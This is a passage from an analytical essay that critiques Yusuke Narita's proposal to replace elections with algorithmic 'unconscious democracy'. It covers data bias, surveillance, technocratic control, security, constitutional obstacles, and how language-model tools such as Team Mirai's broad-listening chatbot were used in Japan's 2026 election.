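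Narita could answer that his system corrects itself constantly, while voters must wait years to correct a government. That is true of policies, which would change with the data. But Azuma's correctability also covers the rules by which a community decides, and continuous measurement does not help much with those. Tang recounts an episode from Taiwan that shows the difference. In 2020 the government published the code and data behind its system for distributing face masks, which it considered fair because everyone was the same distance from a supply. The opposition found that travelling ten kilometres could involve a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside but take ten minutes on the metro in a city. It designed a different method and raised the matter in parliament, and the government adopted the new method within three days.

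If people in the countryside had given up on taking the bus, software relying on behavioural data alone might have wrongly inferred that they did not much want masks. The correction came from a member of parliament, who argued that distance was the wrong measure of fairness and could use the seat to demand an answer. The case also gives Narita's proposal some support, since open code and data let critics fix the rule far faster than an election would have. But they could do so because the government was willing to listen and had opponents it could not easily ignore.

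Keeping votes as one source of data among many, as Narita suggests, would not preserve this power. Suppose the system estimates public opinion by giving votes a weight of 20% and data on people's behaviour a weight of 80%. In a referendum, 70% vote to switch the system off, but the software infers from people's behaviour that only 40% want this. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%, which is less than a majority, so the system stays on. Elections measure opinion and also transfer power, but they can transfer power only if their results are binding.

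The power to vote out a government matters most to people who disagree with its decisions. A student at the Tang and Azuma event asked who decides when a society has to combine its competing plans into one. Azuma replied that a state must act as a single body in diplomacy and national security. He said that uniting divided citizens often involves violence towards some of them, and that reason alone probably cannot do it. If he is right, some people will always live under decisions they reject, however good the data. The chance to vote the government out at the next election is one of the few things a democracy can offer them in return.

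### Narita's case against elections

Narita replies that he is attacking elections, not democracy. Because elections already distort what people want, he sees no reason to treat them as the standard for a new system. Uno's history gives him considerable support. Aristotle thought elections closer to aristocracy and associated democracy with choosing officials by lot. Representative assemblies began in medieval Europe as a way for nobles, clergy and commoners to gain a hearing from their rulers. Rousseau mocked the English for being free only on election day. According to Uno, the institutions people now call democracy took shape only in the 1860s, when John Stuart Mill and Walter Bagehot described them, and they are unlikely to be its final form.

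Uno grants that the argument for letting AI gather the popular will and bypass parliament has some force. He calls this a democratic version of technocracy, or rule by unelected experts. But he doubts that a single general will exists to be gathered, and he expects the argument to serve mainly as a justification for rule by a few. He thinks Russia and China already use technology this way, and that more governments will combine it with the claim to speak for the people. Elections check such claims, because a prime minister who insists that the public supports her can still be voted out. An algorithm's account of what the public wants can be checked only against more data, which the same algorithm interprets.

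Athenians who drew lots for office were still choosing which citizens would govern, and those citizens then argued and decided. Narita's system gives that work to software. He can use Athens to show that democracy is possible without elections, but it does not follow that unconscious democracy is a democracy. Tsutsumibayashi describes democracy as the idea that authority is legitimate only if it derives from the people and pursues their interests. A good algorithm might pursue their interests better than any parliament. It is much less clear that its authority would derive from them, because they would have supplied only information.

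Tsutsumibayashi also sorts defences of democracy into those based on good outcomes, fair procedures and democracy's value in itself. Narita's evidence on growth and the pandemic concerns only outcomes. Someone who values elections because they give every adult an equal vote could accept all of that evidence and still want to keep elections.

The people could vote to adopt unconscious democracy. Tsutsumibayashi expects that they would have to agree to any move from democracy to rule by technology, and that they might do so in return for happiness, health and long life. Those born afterwards would find the new system normal, and it would then be legitimate in the sense that people had a lasting belief in it. But by Rousseau's argument, the voters who adopted it could not bind their children, or even themselves, so a later majority would need some way to get rid of it. Narita could provide one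 by holding a binding referendum every few years on whether to keep the system. That would answer much of the objection that citizens could not remove their rulers, but they would need time and arguments to prepare for the vote, so Narita would be bringing back a good part of the voting and deliberation he set out to abolish.

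## Who would control the system, and is the book a design for one?

Even if citizens could vote unconscious democracy out every few years, the people who ran it between referendums would choose the data, write the objective function, check the results and decide when to switch the software off. One objection to Narita is that this amounts to technocracy.

### Rule by engineers

Touki Yuki criticizes Narita's proposed system in an essay on "democracy in the 21.5th century". According to Nishio's outline, *On Democracy in the 21.5th Century*, Touki thinks that technocrats would dominate the system, that choosing the data and algorithms is itself a problem, and that citizens would lose the initiative.

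Choosing data can decide a policy, even if it sounds like technical work. Suppose a town of 100 adults, 70 of them under 65 and 30 older, is deciding whether to close its restaurants. Closure is supported by 40% of the younger group and 80% of the older one, which makes 52 people, a narrow majority. The engineers decide to infer opinion from card payments. Nine in ten of the younger adults pay by card but only three in ten of the older ones, so the data cover 63 younger people and 9 older ones. If the card users in each group think like everyone else in it, the software estimates 45% support and keeps the restaurants open. The engineers could correct for age and get back to 52%, but only if they noticed the gap and thought it worth correcting.

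Sugitani says the role of experts in unconscious democracy still needs discussion, as do countless other points, but he does not pursue it. Existing democracies also give experts a great deal of power. The Bank of Japan, for example, sets interest rates without asking voters. Narita's engineers would have no elected officials above them, whereas parliament keeps some control over the bank because it wrote the law defining the bank's purpose and must approve its governor.

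The one task Narita leaves people in the book is to reject the algorithm's bad choices. But somebody has to decide which choices are bad enough to reject. If the engineers decide, the veto doesn't protect citizens from them. If citizens decide, they have to learn what the algorithm has chosen, argue about it and vote. Nishio's notes on the book include the complaint that elections burden people with the work of deciding, which an algorithm could do for them. To have a veto they could really use, citizens would have to take back some of that work.

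Citizens who rarely decide anything may also lose the habit of deciding. In 2024 Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University, gave a series of lectures on digital platforms and democracy, *サイバーセキュリティと民主主義*. At one of the round tables that followed, a constitutional lawyer expected algorithmic government to shrink what law and democracy cover. The speaker cited the political philosopher Richard Tuck, who argues that a sovereign people can sleep most of the time and leave daily government to others, as long as it wakes to settle constitutional questions.

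Rintaro Kuramochi, a public-interest lawyer, argues in *『主権者を疑う』を疑え？* (2026), an exchange with the constitutional scholar Keigo Komamura, that postwar politics has kept the Japanese people asleep so successfully that they may be close to permanent sleep. Neither he nor the round-table speaker is discussing Narita, but the veto in Narita's proposal depends on a public that wakes at the right moment.

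Touki would keep voting but replace the old methods with new ones. One new method, though not necessarily the one Touki has in mind, is quadratic voting, which Glen Weyl and Eric Posner have promoted. Each voter gets a fixed number of credits, and casting n votes on one issue uses n² credits. With 100 credits, someone can cast ten votes on a single issue or five on each of four. Voters therefore decide for themselves what to say about how strongly they feel, whereas Narita wants to infer this from their behaviour. HennyGe Wichers (2026) points out in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, which does not mention Narita, that the method misses people who don't know how much they care or have no time to work it out. Narita's system would include these people, but only by having software infer how much they care.

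The engineers in charge might not work for the state. An unconscious democracy would depend on companies for much of its data about what people want, and those companies could change their terms at any time. Yamamoto became interested in their power while advising the government on its Covid-19 contact-tracing app. The civic technology group Code for Japan was developing the app, but Google and Apple would provide the necessary interface only to a country's health authority, and for only one app per country, so the government had to change its plans in a hurry. France regarded its people's health as a matter of sovereignty and built an app without the interface.

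Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang's book *Plurality* contains a similar warning about technology in general. The draft Japanese translation of one chapter, *2-0-1-テクノロジーによる民主主義への攻撃* (2024), describes how machine learning strengthens central surveillance and lets a few engineers set the rules of social life for billions of people.

Narita could require the engineers to publish everything. Yamamoto compares secret algorithms to the Latin Bible, which gave the medieval Church authority over people who could not read it, and likens transparency to Luther's translation into German. But Wichers argues that people can inspect an algorithm's code and still have no way to contest the value choices in it. Taiwan's opposition could contest the rule for distributing masks because it had seats in parliament as well as the data.

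### What the software would need to know

Narita has also called his idea "unconscious sensor democracy", according to notes on one of his videos. The sensors would not always have to identify people. For example, a nightly count of diners in each district gives some indication of how people weigh company against infection. But in the town of 100 adults, the engineers could correct their estimate only if they knew the card users' ages, and to give extra weight to the poor they would need incomes too. Counting people more fairly would therefore require more data about each of them. A secret ballot avoids this conflict because officials can count every vote equally without recording who cast it.

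Statisticians can reduce the danger by adding random noise to results, so that outsiders cannot work out any one person's data. But in most versions of this method, somebody still collects the data first.

Bodily signals would reveal more but would be harder to interpret. Tsutsumibayashi describes a headset, developed by the neuroscientist Junichi Ushiba, that reads brainwaves through the scalp and passes them to computers or robotic hands. Such devices might eventually expose desires that people don't know they have, which would seem to suit a democracy of the unconscious. But Tsutsumibayashi notes that subconscious desires are often inconsistent with one another and may contradict what a person has consciously decided. A woman caring for her father might be tense every evening and still sincerely want to keep him at home. Software that treated her stress as her real preference would wrongly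 count her as favoring nursing homes.

People might want to refuse to supply such data. Those allowed to refuse would lose their say, because the government would have no data on what they wanted. Without a right to refuse, everyone would be under surveillance by law. Existing practice is not reassuring. When Japan revised its telecommunications law in 2022, the original plan required websites and apps to get users' consent before sending details such as browsing and purchase histories to third parties. Yamamoto recounts that business groups, including one that represents Google, Facebook and Amazon, objected, and the final version let companies notify users or disclose the transfers publicly instead.

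Many people might not mind who has the data. A researcher from a private company said at one of the round tables that it hardly matters whether the state or a company has it, so long as people get something in return, and that platforms give back far more than the state. That helps explain why people accept free maps and email, but they can't opt out of being governed the way they can stop using a map.

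People who know they are being watched may also become more cautious. In the presentation *憲法調和的なAI社会は可能か？*, Yamamoto imagines a student whom an employer rejects after its AI profiles the candidates. The student learns that the AI used social media, and wonders whether the reason was being online friends with an activist or having liked a foreign dissident's photograph years earlier. The employer refuses to explain, citing trade secrets. Other companies that use the same system also reject the student, who drifts into low-paid work.

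Anyone who heard this story would hesitate to like such a photograph. Narita's system would study populations rather than select job applicants, so citizens would not need the same caution if the government used their data only for that purpose. But they would have to trust the government to do so, and officials would be tempted to search the same records for tax evaders or protesters.

Ohya described a related form of government in *Society 5.0 と人格なき統治*, before Narita's book appeared. He finds "governance without persons" at the centre of Japan's official plan for merging digital and physical space, meaning that people matter as objects of observation instead of as agents who decide for themselves. He sees advantages in this, including more efficient use of resources and a society that can keep working through a pandemic. But he also thinks that lying, leniency and disobedience, which look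 like defects, have had a legitimate place in government through law.

A police officer can let a driver off with a warning, and a restaurant owner can defy a closure order and argue her case in court. Unconscious democracy would leave some room for disobedience, because widespread defiance would be evidence that the software was wrong about what the public wanted. A single owner with a good argument would have less room, since her defiance would hardly change the average.

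The companies that hold the data can also influence the behaviour that produces it. Yamamoto admits that he opens TikTok and loses half an hour. He argues that platforms make money from fast, reflexive thinking, so they have little reason to encourage reflection. Software that learned from his viewing might treat it as a preference for more short videos. A platform could also change what people seemed to want from government by altering its recommendations. Elections can be manipulated too. Yamamoto cites Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that allegedly used Facebook data to steer voters in the 2016 American election. But an election campaign gives voters competing accounts and a deadline for deciding, whereas under unconscious democracy nobody would know which evening's scrolling had changed a policy.

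### Agitation or design?

These critics treat the book as a plan to carry out, though its tone sometimes suggests otherwise. Sugitani finds provocative language throughout, but he thinks the book is too well sourced to be a whim. Narita insists that he is not being cynical when he says that young people's votes will change nothing in Japan. He wants to change the rules of the game, which he calls "nothing less than a revolution". The author's note in the National Diet Library's catalogue describes his field as the "imagination and design" of business and public policy, using data, algorithms and poems.

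The plan is fairly specific about how the system would turn data into policy. But Sugitani's summary mentions no constitutional way to adopt the system, no defence against attack, no right of appeal and no procedure for software failures, and none of these would be easy to add.

Japan's constitution requires both houses of parliament to consist of elected members, so abolishing elections would take at least an amendment, and even that might not be enough. Komamura, as Kuramochi summarises him, distinguishes the power to amend a constitution from the power to make one, and suspects that Japan made an entirely new constitution after the war while claiming to amend the old one. Replacing elections with software would raise the same suspicion that a new constitution was being passed off as an amendment.

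Security is just as difficult. Yamamoto warns of "fake crowds", such as the accounts on X posing as American voters that Microsoft reported in 2023. Suppose 48 of a town's 100 residents want a policy, and an attacker adds five fake residents who appear to want it. Support rises to 53 out of 105, a narrow majority. Officials can recount paper ballots, but to find the fake residents they would have to check that each stream of data came from a real person, which would require knowing even more about everyone.

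A restaurant owner who thought the software had misjudged her town would need a court to hear her appeal, and the judge would need a standard other than the software's own. The system could also fail when people most needed it, since an earthquake that cut off electricity and phones would stop data from the hardest-hit district.

Narita gave his own account of *Democracy in the 22nd Century* on 19 November 2022, four months after it appeared, in a live audio conversation on Twitter with Ken Suzuki. Suzuki runs a company and wrote *なめらかな社会とその敵*, which proposes new systems of money and voting. Narita had commented on that book so extensively that Suzuki regards him as almost a co-author. According to a listener's running notes, *24世紀の社会とは*, Narita said he had written his book as if he were giving a speech or agitating. He said the idea of using digital technology to develop democracy was old,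 and he wanted to see what would happen if it reached ten or a hundred times as many people.

Suzuki observed that Narita was stirring people up without getting involved, and Narita replied that this was deliberate. He thought today's culture values only practice and has too few visionaries. He said Rousseau and Marx organised nothing themselves and kept writing down fantasies and criticising other people. Suzuki largely agreed, saying that anyone who runs a business has to become realistic at some point. He recalled the philosopher Kojin Karatani, whom he considered a great thinker but hopeless at running an organisation. Narita added that Karatani's group could not even manage its membership list.

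This is a reasonable defence of writing the book. Few political ideas start with a budget and a timetable, and someone who had to solve every practical problem first would never publish. But Narita's history is wrong. Marx sat on the governing council of the International Working Men's Association, and Rousseau drafted constitutional plans for Corsica and Poland. If the book is agitation, it is unfair to criticise it for lacking an appeals procedure, but Narita also cannot use it to show that a country could be run this way.

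Suzuki admitted that trying to make his own proposals usable had produced contradictions between the concepts and their implementation. Narita thought Suzuki had not been radical enough. Suzuki's voting system lets people divide themselves among several positions, but each individual still decides on the division. Narita suggested building up from cells instead, and accepted that this would make the argument even harder to understand. He also mentioned that Azuma had summoned him and lectured him for three hours about Rousseau. The listener's notes record no reply from Narita to Azuma, and nothing about who would control the data.

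Komamura has come closer to a workable design. His 2023 book *主権者を疑う* (*Doubting the Sovereign*) discusses unconscious democracy alongside other alternatives to elections, such as choosing citizens by lot. According to Kuramochi, he proposes reorganising parliament into a deliberating house and a "calculation house" (計算院). Algorithms in the calculation house would extract the public's leanings on each issue from a database, and the deliberating house would have to confront these findings as a challenge to its own reasoning. Engineers would still run the calculation house, but they could only embarrass the legislators, not overrule them. Kuramochi asks what could bring about such a future in Japan, where politicians, ministries and courts are the slowest to adopt digital technology.

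### Broad listening after ChatGPT

Narita's book came out less than five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a July 2023 comment that Nishio preserved, an unnamed reader saw unconscious democracy as fully automated broad listening. The reader suggested that people had misunderstood the book, and called the idea irresponsible or delusional, because they had not yet seen what language models could do.

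A government that wanted to know what thousands of people thought, in their own words, used to need staff to read all the answers. Language models can now summarise them and draft a common position. In 2024 a team led by Michael Henry Tessler of Google DeepMind tested such a system, the "Habermas Machine", on more than 5,700 people discussing divisive political issues. Wichers reports that participants preferred its statements of their group's view to human-written ones, and that their disagreements narrowed. She objects that the designers had made agreement the measure of success before anyone began to talk.

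These systems work on opinions that people have chosen to express. A model that can summarise a letter may still be unable to infer a person's political wishes from a restaurant bill. Better software also does not settle how much each person's wishes should count.

In Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai practised broad listening by using a chatbot to explain its proposals to voters and ask what they cared about. The party fielded more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Voters wanted quick relief from rising prices, and other parties were offering to cut the consumption tax. But a significant minority of voters doubted that a cut was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programmes, and Team Mirai chose to represent them. It won 11 seats, more than double its target, with more than three million votes, almost 7% of the total.

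An algorithm that followed the majority would probably have cut the tax. Team Mirai's politicians used what they heard to find people whom other parties had overlooked, and took a position that everyone else could vote against. The party received only about one suggestion for every 500 votes, too few to justify the position by themselves, and its authority to argue for that position in parliament came from the votes.

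Wichers distinguishes between tools that feed into democratic conflict and tools that replace it. Team Mirai's chatbot was mostly the first kind, while unconscious democracy would be the second. The party's success is therefore evidence that software can help elected politicians listen, but not that a country could do without them. Narita complains that elections convey too little information too slowly, and Tang has likewise said that a vote transmits only a few bits every few years. Broad listening offers an answer to this complaint by adding information while keeping the vote.

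Even so, engineers had some influence over what Team Mirai could hear. The party released part of the chatbot's code, which contained a list of blocked words that limited its answers on some issues. The chatbot also relied on Claude, a language model with restrictions set by its developer, Anthropic. Wichers says it is unclear whether the party knew about the blocked words.

Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall, whose work Wichers describes, found a larger distortion in other chatbots' voting advice for the same election. Five major chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to simulated voters with left-leaning views, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because most major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI companies from collecting their articles, while the Communist Party's website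 and newspaper were freely available. Voters could ignore the advice, but a government that took its goals from the same models might have turned the error into policy before anyone noticed.
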